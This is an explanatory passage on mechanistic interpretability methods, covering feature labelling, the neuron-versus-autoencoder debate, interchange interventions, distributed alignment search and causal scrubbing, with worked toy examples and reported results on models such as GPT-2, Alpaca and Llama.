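Even an accurate description of what activates a feature may give little idea of its effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two features in a language model that both respond to the word "green" in similar contexts. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged, but changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue. This second feature feeds into features for writing colour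 codes.

To see how often this matters, Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 means always putting the right feature first and guessing would average 0.5. Given only the strongest examples, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into improved the score to 0.355. These figures are rough because there were only ten groups.

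Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar gap in a neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. An automated label based on when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Anyone reading the inputs would see software and scripture and might well conclude that the neuron had no coherent meaning.

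Labels can also depend on the text researchers use. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons the field turned away from neurons, citing a 2021 finding that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. The label "Colorado" would look almost perfect on text that rarely mentions tornadoes, but it could have poor precision on weather reports. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate what models would do in unfamiliar situations. Scores on ordinary text are weakest as evidence about those situations. Researchers also need a control, since some methods find plausible-looking features even in networks with random weights.

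### Neurons or learned features

All these tests depend on the researcher having chosen a sensible thing to label. For several years, most of the field believed that single neurons were the wrong choice. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition is the cause, no label for such a neuron could be both short and accurate. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders.

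Barez and colleagues list several labelling problems specific to sparse autoencoders, including duplicated features, splitting, absorption and instability. In splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so "dog" might become a set of breeds. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one activates instead. A "dog" feature might then be inactive for poodles, and its recall would be low however well the label was chosen. Instability means that retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. It is then unclear whether a well-labelled feature belongs to the network or to that particular autoencoder.

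In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped make the case against neurons, revived the case for them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread its early evidence. One example is the InceptionV1 circuit that originally illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seems to spread over dog neurons. The superposition account requires a later neuron to read that combination and recover the car. Cammarata now says that none does, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

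Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the improved version were. The essay attributes most of the earlier confusion to faults in the architecture and to weak tools.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation range. In one 2023 project, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in another only about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable, even on the most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so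 the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures can't be compared directly.

Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing", and treats it as a rough guide. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is called recursive generalisation in the essay, meaning that a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones. The neuron's history explains the combination, but someone determined to find a link could see one in almost any mixture after the fact.

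Testing new inputs can settle some of these cases. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If so, it should respond to V shapes in pictures with neither a cat nor a car, and should not respond to cats whose faces show no V. The same report includes several objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but not a significant change to what is known overall. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, says that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible, because a person can know what most neurons respond to and still have little idea how they work together.

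Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, support part of Cammarata's case. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one passage and an unrelated concept in another without adding to that 1 per cent. The result therefore shows that a neuron's contribution is usually clear in context, but not that one label covers all its activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches.

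Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring those features. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in the image classifier AlexNet gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this result may be weak evidence about current language models, particularly if Cammarata is right about the effect of architecture.

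The best units to label may differ between parts of the same network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping features in the running sum that a transformer's layers add to, but not in the neurons, because the running sum has to hold far more information than it has dimensions, while overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is correct, researchers could label neurons directly and would need learned features only for the running sum. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a set of units by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for the purpose at hand, and would not expect there to be a single correct division.

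When a network is written down as an algorithm, the number of units matters as well as their clarity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had an accurate label, 286,000 active parts for a single token would be far too many for a person to follow as an algorithm. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

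## Checking each feature's causal role

A correct label describes what makes a feature active. To write an algorithm, a researcher also has to find out how the rest of the network uses that feature, usually by changing its activation and watching the output.

### What removing a feature shows

The network in the worked example outputs "dog" when 0.8t + 0.4n − 0.6 is above zero, where t is the fur activation and n is the nose activation. Setting t to zero makes every output "cat", which changes 500 of the 1,000 outputs, so fur affects the output. But this result fits both the true rule, "dog if the fur is dog-like", and the false rule, "dog only if both features are dog-like", because both rules give "cat" for every animal with cat-like fur.

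The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the activation. If the researcher sets t to its average of 0.5, the score becomes 0.4n − 0.2, and the nose decides every answer. Fur and nose match in 980 of the photographs, so only 20 answers change. This ablation makes t look almost irrelevant, although t decides every answer in the intact network and looks essential under the other kind of ablation.

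In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism of attribution methods, which give each part of a network a single number for its contribution to the output. That number doesn't show what information the part contains or what later parts combine that information with. The drop in performance after an ablation is also a single number, so the criticism applies to it too.

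### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces an activation with its value on another input and compares the result with a prediction. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, and the researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons holds the first sum. The test has five steps:

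1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
2. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
3. Run the network on the base, but give those neurons the recorded activations and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The source's first sum, 4 + 5 = 9, replaces the base's 1 + 2 = 3, and adding the base's third number gives 12.
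5. Check whether the network also gives 12.

If the neurons held only the first number, the network would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they held the total, it would give 15. An ablation would show only that the answer was no longer 6.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which network and algorithm agree. In the form used by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, it is

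IIA = (1/|D|²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ A(b; V ← s) = κ(N(b; h ← s)) ]

D is the set of inputs, and the sums run over every base b and every source s in D. A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's answer on b when its variable V is set to the value it has on s. N(b; h ← s) is the network's output on b when the matching activations h are set to their values on s. κ turns that output into an answer, for example by picking the highest score, and 1[…] is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Large input sets have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers usually test a random sample.

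If the answers agree for every pair and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. The general definition covers other interventions as well as swaps. As Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state it, every input x and intervention i must satisfy

τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

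where τ translates from the network to the algorithm. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes have to end at the same values.

The algorithm can still be much simpler than the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) breaks this simplification into three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For instance, "The fur decides" leaves out the nose activation, and in a more realistic network it would also treat a range of fur activations as the single value "dog-like".

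### Random swaps in the dog-and-cat network

Suppose a researcher draws two of the 1,000 photographs at random and copies the fur activation from one (the source) into the network's run on the other (the base). Half the photographs show dog-like fur and half show a cat-like nose, so each combination of source fur and base nose makes up a quarter of the swaps.

| Fur from source | Nose in base | Share of swaps | Score after swap | Network's answer | "Dog only if both are dog-like" |
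|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 25% | −0.6 | cat | cat |
| cat | dog | 25% | −0.2 | cat | cat |
| dog | cat | 25% | 0.2 | dog | cat |
| dog | dog | 25% | 0.6 | dog | dog |

The false rule matches the network on 99 per cent of photographs but only 75 per cent of swaps, while "the fur decides" matches it on every swap. The false rule fails whenever an image combines dog-like fur with a cat-like nose. Only 1 per cent of the photographs have that combination, but random swaps break the link between fur and nose and produce it a quarter of the time. Ten random swaps have about a 6 per cent chance of missing the mistake. Swaps would work just as well if the set didn't include the 20 photographs with that combination.

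Swaps test what t does, but they don't show what it represents. As with Redwood's replacements, a wrong label can go unnoticed. If fur and nose always matched, t could be labelled a nose detector when it actually detects fur, and the IIA would still be 100 per cent.

A high IIA is also weaker evidence when the variable is close to the output. If the researcher tests the false rule by swapping the score instead of the fur activation, the IIA is 99 per cent, because copying the score also copies the answer.

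### Right on every input, wrong inside

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network that always answers correctly but fails the test. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to answer "true" only if both are true. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. It is right on all four possible inputs.

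The proposed algorithm stores the first input in h₁ and the second in h₂, then combines them with a logical AND. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so the two variables allow 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's in six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent.

The algorithm and the network disagree, for example, when we copy h₁ from a run on (true, false) into a run on (false, true). The algorithm now has "true" for both variables and outputs "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". When the first input is true, h₁ is 0.45 or 0.5 depending on the second input, so h₁ doesn't store the first input alone.

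The figure of 81.25 per cent overstates how well the algorithm describes the network. The algorithm's answer is "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent. For the other eight, the network gives the expected "true" only twice, and both times the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. An IIA therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of a network that always gives the most common answer.

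Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step to match the algorithm's answer after a swap. Its answers to the four inputs stayed the same, but its IIA rose to 100 per cent. So two networks can give the same answers to every input even though only one follows the algorithm in the proposed parts.

### Learning which directions to swap

A low IIA counts against the algorithm and the alignment together, so the algorithm may be right and the researcher may have swapped the wrong activations. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues show this with another network that computes AND:

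h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. Each neuron mixes the two inputs, so swapping single neurons gives wrong answers. Apart from rounding, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, and 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁ equals x₂. Swapping these combinations gives an IIA of 100 per cent. The network therefore implements the algorithm, but it represents the inputs along directions rotated 20 degrees from its neurons.

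To swap along a direction v of length 1, the researcher changes only the part of the activations that lies along it:

new h = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Here v·h is the reading along v, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1) on the base and (1, 3) on the source, the readings are 2 and 3. The swap adds (3 − 2) × v = (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation, which gives (2.6, 1.8). The reading is now 3, as on the source, and the part of the base activation at right angles to v is unchanged.

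Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and the number of directions to assign to each variable. The search starts with random directions, makes swaps along them, and compares the network's answers with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the directions slightly to reduce the disagreement and repeats this over many pairs of inputs. The network's weights and the algorithm's rules stay fixed.

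Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that receives four objects and outputs true if the first two and the last two are both matching pairs, or if neither is. "A, A, B, B" and "A, B, C, D" therefore both count as true. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. With learned directions, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100 per cent in the first layer. The best alignment with groups of neurons found by a systematic search reached only 60 per cent.

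They also checked whether the directions for "the first pair matches" might store the objects themselves. They searched within those directions for a smaller set that stored the identity of the first object, and found none that scored above chance. The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 100 per cent. But the directions for this variable could be split into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. The model was storing the two words separately at that point, and swapping both also swapped the relation between them. An algorithm can therefore have a perfect IIA even when it misdescribes what a variable stores.

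### Price limits in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They extended the method so that training also sets how many directions each variable gets. Each prompt contained a lower limit, an upper limit and a price, with an instruction to answer "yes" only if the price lay between the limits. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

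They compared four algorithms, all of which would answer every question correctly:

- one that checks whether the price is above the lower limit, and leaves the upper limit to the final step
- one that checks each limit separately and combines the results
- one that finds the midpoint between the limits and measures how far away the price is
- one that stores the two limits together as a range and compares the price with it at the end

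The first two algorithms had an IIA at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for random directions. The midpoint and range algorithms peaked at around 72 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for random directions. Alpaca therefore seems to represent the results of the limit checks. Wu and colleagues found that the alignment also held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

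The experiment tests four algorithms, but it rules out less than that might suggest. The algorithm that checks only the lower limit is a less detailed version of the one that checks both, so the two are compatible. All four also treat comparing two numbers as a single step, so the experiment doesn't show how Alpaca works out that 3.50 is more than 1.30.

### How well the methods find variables

These studies use different tasks and models, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores different methods on the same variables in the same models. Most of its tests involve finding a variable in a transformer's running sum, and they count only questions that the model answers correctly.

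For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. The base might be 17 + 25, which carries a one, and the source 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the swap moves only the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B on this variable and two others. The first figure is the average IIA over all layers and the second is the IIA at the best layer, both in per cent.

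| Units swapped | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 78 / 93 | 69 / 77 | 52 / 66 |
| Selected single entries of the running sum | 57 / 66 | 64 / 69 | 52 / 64 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 56 / 66 | 64 / 73 | 41 / 60 |
| All activations at that point | 49 / 69 | 52 / 61 | 35 / 46 |

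Distributed alignment search performed best overall on the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because it is the only method that uses the proposed algorithm to build its directions. The other methods use the algorithm only to choose among ready-made units.

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to find better units than the raw entries of the running sum, but across the tasks their features were no better. The comparison used publicly available autoencoders and known variables, so the features may still help researchers discover variables nobody has thought of. The comparison also doesn't settle the earlier dispute over neurons, because the entries of the running sum are not the neurons that Cammarata defends.

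No method reliably found the carried one. Results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Llama results as only faint signs of success. These models may not carry a one at all, or they may represent it in a form that no set of directions captures.

A follow-up competition tested that second possibility. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the only team to enter this part of the competition added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. The average IIA in Llama rose from 75 to 84 per cent for the continent of a city, but fell from 54 to 53 per cent for the carried one in addition problems. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough translation may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so even the improvements need further checks.

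### Activations that no input produces

Some swaps put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. In the AND network with an IIA of 81.25 per cent, the failed swap combined h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.5. Only the input (true, false) produces that value of h₁, and only (false, true) produces that value of h₂, so no input produces both. One could object that the network's behaviour in an impossible state is not evidence of how it normally works.

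Mueller and colleagues cite several studies that defend swaps by arguing that each part takes only values it actually has on some input. Adding noise or setting an activation to a constant doesn't guarantee this. But this defence applies to each part separately, whereas the objection is about combinations of values.

But ruling out unusual combinations would make the test much weaker. The false rule for the dog-and-cat network failed so often because the swaps produced a combination that is rare in the photographs. In the AND network, the unusual state exposed a real fault in the explanation, since h₁ was supposed to store the first input but depended on both. Where a few natural examples of a combination exist, a researcher can compare them with the swapped runs. The ten photographs with dog-like fur and a cat-like nose have a score of 0.2, the same as in the swapped runs.

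### Dormant pathways

Learned directions make the problem worse, because training looks for whatever produces the predicted answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a swap can succeed by activating a part of the network that normally does nothing. Their smallest example takes in a number x and returns it unchanged:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

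The number reaches the output through h₃. The activation h₁ varies with the input, but no later computation uses it. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, so this pathway is dormant.

We can also swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Swapping from an input of 5 into a run on 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been swapped. The swap makes h₂ nonzero because h₁ differs between the two inputs, and h₂ then changes the output. This direction has an IIA of 100 per cent, although the network does not normally send x through it.

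Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They trained a direction to encode the order of the two names, once among the neurons of one layer and once in the running sum after that layer. A successful swap should make the model prefer "John".

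They also devised a check that removes the part of the direction that can't affect anything later in the network and repeats the swap. The layer has 3,072 neurons, but weights then reduce their activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no later effect. If the direction is genuine, most of the swap's effect should remain.

| Part swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
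|---|---|---|
| Direction among the layer's neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the layer's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The direction among the neurons loses most of its effect in the check. Swapping every neuron in the layer should transfer at least as much information, but it doesn't reproduce the effect at all. The direction in the running sum passes the check.

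In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that the suspect direction failed the ordinary test because it changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they would read as a failure to find anything. They add that the fall in preference can mislead, since a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50 per cent but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues prefer that measure because several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, and three parts with this much effect would together change the answer.

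Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects genuine directions. In the small example, they remove the ignored part of the h₃ direction, repeat the swap from 5 into 1, and get 1.8. They get this figure because they leave the remaining direction at its reduced length. The check that Makelov and colleagues describe swaps the whole reading along the line, which is equivalent to restoring the direction to length 1, and gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 under this check, because only one combination of the three activations affects the output. The example is too small to show whether the check works, so the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

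Part of the dispute is about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues think such directions reflect how a network spreads information over its activations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between active and dormant is artificial in the small example, since a different choice of axes would reverse the two. In GPT-2, changing the axes this way would mean mixing activations from different components, so it is harder to argue that the distinction is artificial there.

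The two groups largely agree about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the order of the names in the running sum, with an IIA of about 70 per cent, but hardly any trace of it among the neurons. They recommend training directions on many examples and testing them on others. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had instead trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may do nothing more general than return the source's answer.

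### When no single algorithm fits

An IIA of 70 per cent is hard to interpret, because the algorithm might be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or a misleading account of all of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) suggests dividing the inputs among several algorithms.

Researchers trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Swapping activations between inputs showed that the model held the three numbers separately in the early layers and only their total by the last layer. In the layers between, an algorithm that adds the first two numbers first matched the model better than one that starts with a different pair, but no algorithm with a real intermediate step matched it on every input.

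Their method first records, for each algorithm and each pair of inputs, whether swaps between the two inputs succeed. It then assigns as many inputs as it can to one algorithm while keeping the IIA above a chosen threshold, and repeats this with the remaining inputs. Any input that fits none of the algorithms is assigned to a trivial one whose only variable is the final answer. The trivial algorithm explains nothing, because it always passes, for the same reason that swapping the score did in the dog-and-cat network. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report the strength of the explanation, which is the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms.

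A stricter threshold usually lowers the strength, but combining algorithms recovers some of it. In a second task, GPT-2 Small determined whether each of 64 logical expressions was true. When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 100 per cent, some single algorithms covered half the expressions or fewer, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the single algorithms already covered every expression, so combining them added nothing.

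A combination can also hide a simpler rule. Suppose a researcher explains the dog-and-cat network with "dog only if both nose and fur are dog-like" for photographs with a dog-like nose, and "dog if either is dog-like" for photographs with a cat-like nose. Each rule is false for the network as a whole but passes every swap within its own group. Together, they are equivalent to the simpler rule "dog only if the fur is dog-like". A person can name the property that divides the photographs in this example, but the method used by Pîslar and colleagues returns a list of inputs for each algorithm. Someone still has to work out what the inputs on each list have in common before the combination can serve as an algorithm for new ones.

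## Testing the explanation as a whole

An interchange intervention usually tests one variable and leaves the rest of the network alone. But an explanation also implies that the parts it omits don't matter. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests both kinds of claim in a single run by making as many replacements as the explanation permits.

### How causal scrubbing works

Chan and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards. Each run has five steps:

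1. Draw a reference input at random from the test set. Its correct answer is the standard for the whole run.
2. Find the activations that feed into the output. For each one that has a counterpart in the explanation, draw a new input that gives the counterpart the same value as the reference input does.
3. Treat each new input as the reference for its own activation, and repeat step 2 for whatever feeds into that activation. Continue back to the network's input.
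4. For activations with no counterpart, use their values on an input drawn from anywhere in the test set. Activations that feed into the same step share one such input.
5. Compute forwards from all these values and record the output.

The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average performance with the intact network's. If the explanation is right, the replacements remove only information that the network doesn't use, so performance should stay about the same.

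Chan and colleagues take every replacement from a real input because a constant can give the wrong result. Suppose a network relies on one module but has a backup that takes over when that module outputs zero. Setting the module's output to zero activates the backup, so the module looks useless. If we instead replace the output with the one the module produced on another input, the backup stays off, the network receives the wrong information, and performance falls.

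### How a false rule passes

In the worked example, where the score is 0.8t + 0.4n − 0.6, the network's answer depends only on the fur. The rule "dog only if both fur and nose are dog-like" is therefore false, but causal scrubbing gives little evidence against it.

If the reference photograph has cat-like fur and a cat-like nose, the rule's variable "both are dog-like" is false for it, so the next photograph comes from the 510 for which that variable is also false. In 490 of those, both features are cat-like. If the next photograph is one of these, the fur activation comes from some photograph with cat-like fur, the nose activation comes from some photograph with a cat-like nose, and the answer is still "cat". The answer changes only if the next photograph is one of the ten with dog-like fur and a cat-like nose.

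Over all reference photographs, the share of runs that keep the network's original answer is

0.49 × 1 + 0.50 × (500/510) + 0.01 × (10/510) ≈ 0.98

The first term covers photographs with two dog-like features, the second covers those the network classifies as "cat", and the third covers the ten with dog-like fur and a cat-like nose.

The same rule matched the network on only 75 per cent of random swaps, because a quarter of them paired dog-like fur with a cat-like nose. In causal scrubbing, the fur and nose values must both match the same intermediate photograph, so dog-like fur meets a cat-like nose in 1 per cent of runs, as often as in the photographs. Chan and colleagues prove the general result that the values reaching each step of the explanation occur together as often as they do on ordinary inputs. This avoids many of the unnatural combinations that critics of swaps object to, but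 it also means that a rule can be wrong about a rare combination with little effect on its score.

The mistake is easy to catch by looking at the results for each photograph, because the ten with dog-like fur and a cat-like nose keep their answer in only 2 per cent of runs. A test set with equal numbers of all four combinations also reveals it. The table shows the effect of using such a test set. It also includes a second measure, the average margin, which is how far the score lies, on average, on the side of the network's original answer.

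| Explanation | Answers kept | Answers kept in the balanced set | Average margin in the original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 100% | 100% | 0.59 |
| "Dog" only if both are dog-like | 98% | 67% | 0.58 |
| "Dog" if either is dog-like | 98% | 67% | 0.58 |
| The fur activation decides | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| The nose activation decides | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |

Scrubbing easily rejects the claim that the nose activation alone decides the answer, because under that claim the fur activation can be replaced freely, and replacing it makes the answers random. In this example, scrubbing is much better at detecting that an explanation omits an important part than at detecting that the rule joining the parts is wrong.

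The explanation "the fur activation decides" preserves every answer but not every score, and its margin is lower than that of either false rule. It allows the nose activation to come from any photograph, so in half the runs that activation has the wrong value and the score moves by 0.4, which is never enough to change the answer. A researcher who measured only the margin would therefore prefer a false rule to the true one.

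### Loss recovered

The usual measure is the network's loss, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A confident wrong answer has a very high loss. Chan and colleagues turn the result into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_network) × 100%

L_network is the intact network's loss, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements. L_baseline is the loss when the explanation accounts for nothing, and its value depends on how that case is defined.

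For the parenthesis checker, the baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. This is 4.30, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network. The baseline is high because the network is almost always certain, and its answers are wrong in 39 per cent of cases after shuffling. One of Chan and colleagues' explanations had a scrubbed loss of 0.52, so it recovered (4.30 − 0.52)/4.30, or 88 per cent, of the loss.

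A different baseline would ignore the string and always give a probability of about 26 per cent, the share of strings that are balanced. Its loss would be about 0.57. Against this baseline, the same explanation recovers only about 9 per cent. The most detailed explanation in the study had a loss of 1.22, so it recovers 72 per cent against the first baseline and about −113 per cent against the second.

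Chan and colleagues chose shuffling because they want to explain the network's guesses, including its confidence in them. They accept that the percentage can fall below zero or exceed 100 and "is not very meaningful as a fraction". It can be used to rank explanations of the same network against the same baseline, but comparing 88% from one study with 77% from another is much riskier.

### The parenthesis checker

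The hypothesised algorithm for the parenthesis checker reads the string from right to left. Let pᵢ be the share of opening parentheses from position i to the end. The string is balanced if p₁ = 0.5, meaning that it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and no pᵢ is above 0.5, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a later closing one to match it.

Chan and colleagues began with the broad claim in the first row below and revised it. They tested each version on 2,000 scrubbed runs.

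| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads check the totals, a third checks every position | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of what the two heads read | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The second version, with details of how the third head checks each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
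| The same, with a corrected formula for the shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Details for all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The first revision concerned strings such as ")(()", which have equal totals but start with a closing parenthesis. The two heads treat these as unbalanced, and adding this to the explanation halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. Chan and colleagues point out that the original score of 88 per cent gave no sign of a mistake. The conditions "equal totals" and "equal totals with an opening parenthesis first" nearly always agree, so the test penalised confusing them only lightly.

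The corrected formula came from studying the head that computes the shares. The head was supposed to give weight only to the current position and later ones, but it also gives some to earlier ones. Allowing for this raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent.

An explanation can also score high when the claim being tested contributes little to the score. According to the third version, the two heads depend on an earlier head's output at the first parenthesis. When the group replaced that output with its value on a random string, the score fell only from 88 to 84 per cent. The earlier head seems to matter, but most of the score doesn't depend on describing it correctly.

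Chan and colleagues made the account of the third head more specific by splitting what it reads into several parts, each of which could come from a different string. This permits more replacements, so the score should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose from 77 to 84 per cent. Some strings carried signs of imbalance that the explanation had missed, and mixing parts from several strings diluted those signs. They rejected the improvement, reasoning that anyone who allows the parts to come from different strings must also allow them to come from the same one.

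Even the most detailed version of the explanation kept an accuracy of 82 per cent, compared with about 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". It evidently captures part of the computation, but the remaining errors add a lot to the loss because the network is confident in its answers.

### Induction heads

The second study examined induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text contains "Dursley" and later "Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "urs" and predicts the token that followed it, "ley".

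An attention head takes a query from the current position, which describes what to look for, and compares it with a key from each position up to and including the current one. Where the query and key match, the head copies that position's value. In the simple account of induction, a head in the first layer labels each token with the one before it, so "ley" gets the label "urs". The induction head in the second layer uses the current token, "urs", as its query, finds the key with that label, and copies the value "ley".

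Chan and colleagues tested this account on a language model with two layers of eight heads each. They limited the test to tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from another text. The scores are fractions of this 0.053 gap.

Each part of the simple account scored higher alone than all three did together. Restricting the values to the tokens themselves recovered 90 per cent, restricting the keys to the previous token recovered 79 per cent, and restricting the queries to the current token recovered 51 per cent. Applying all three restrictions recovered 35 per cent. The group then revised the account step by step.

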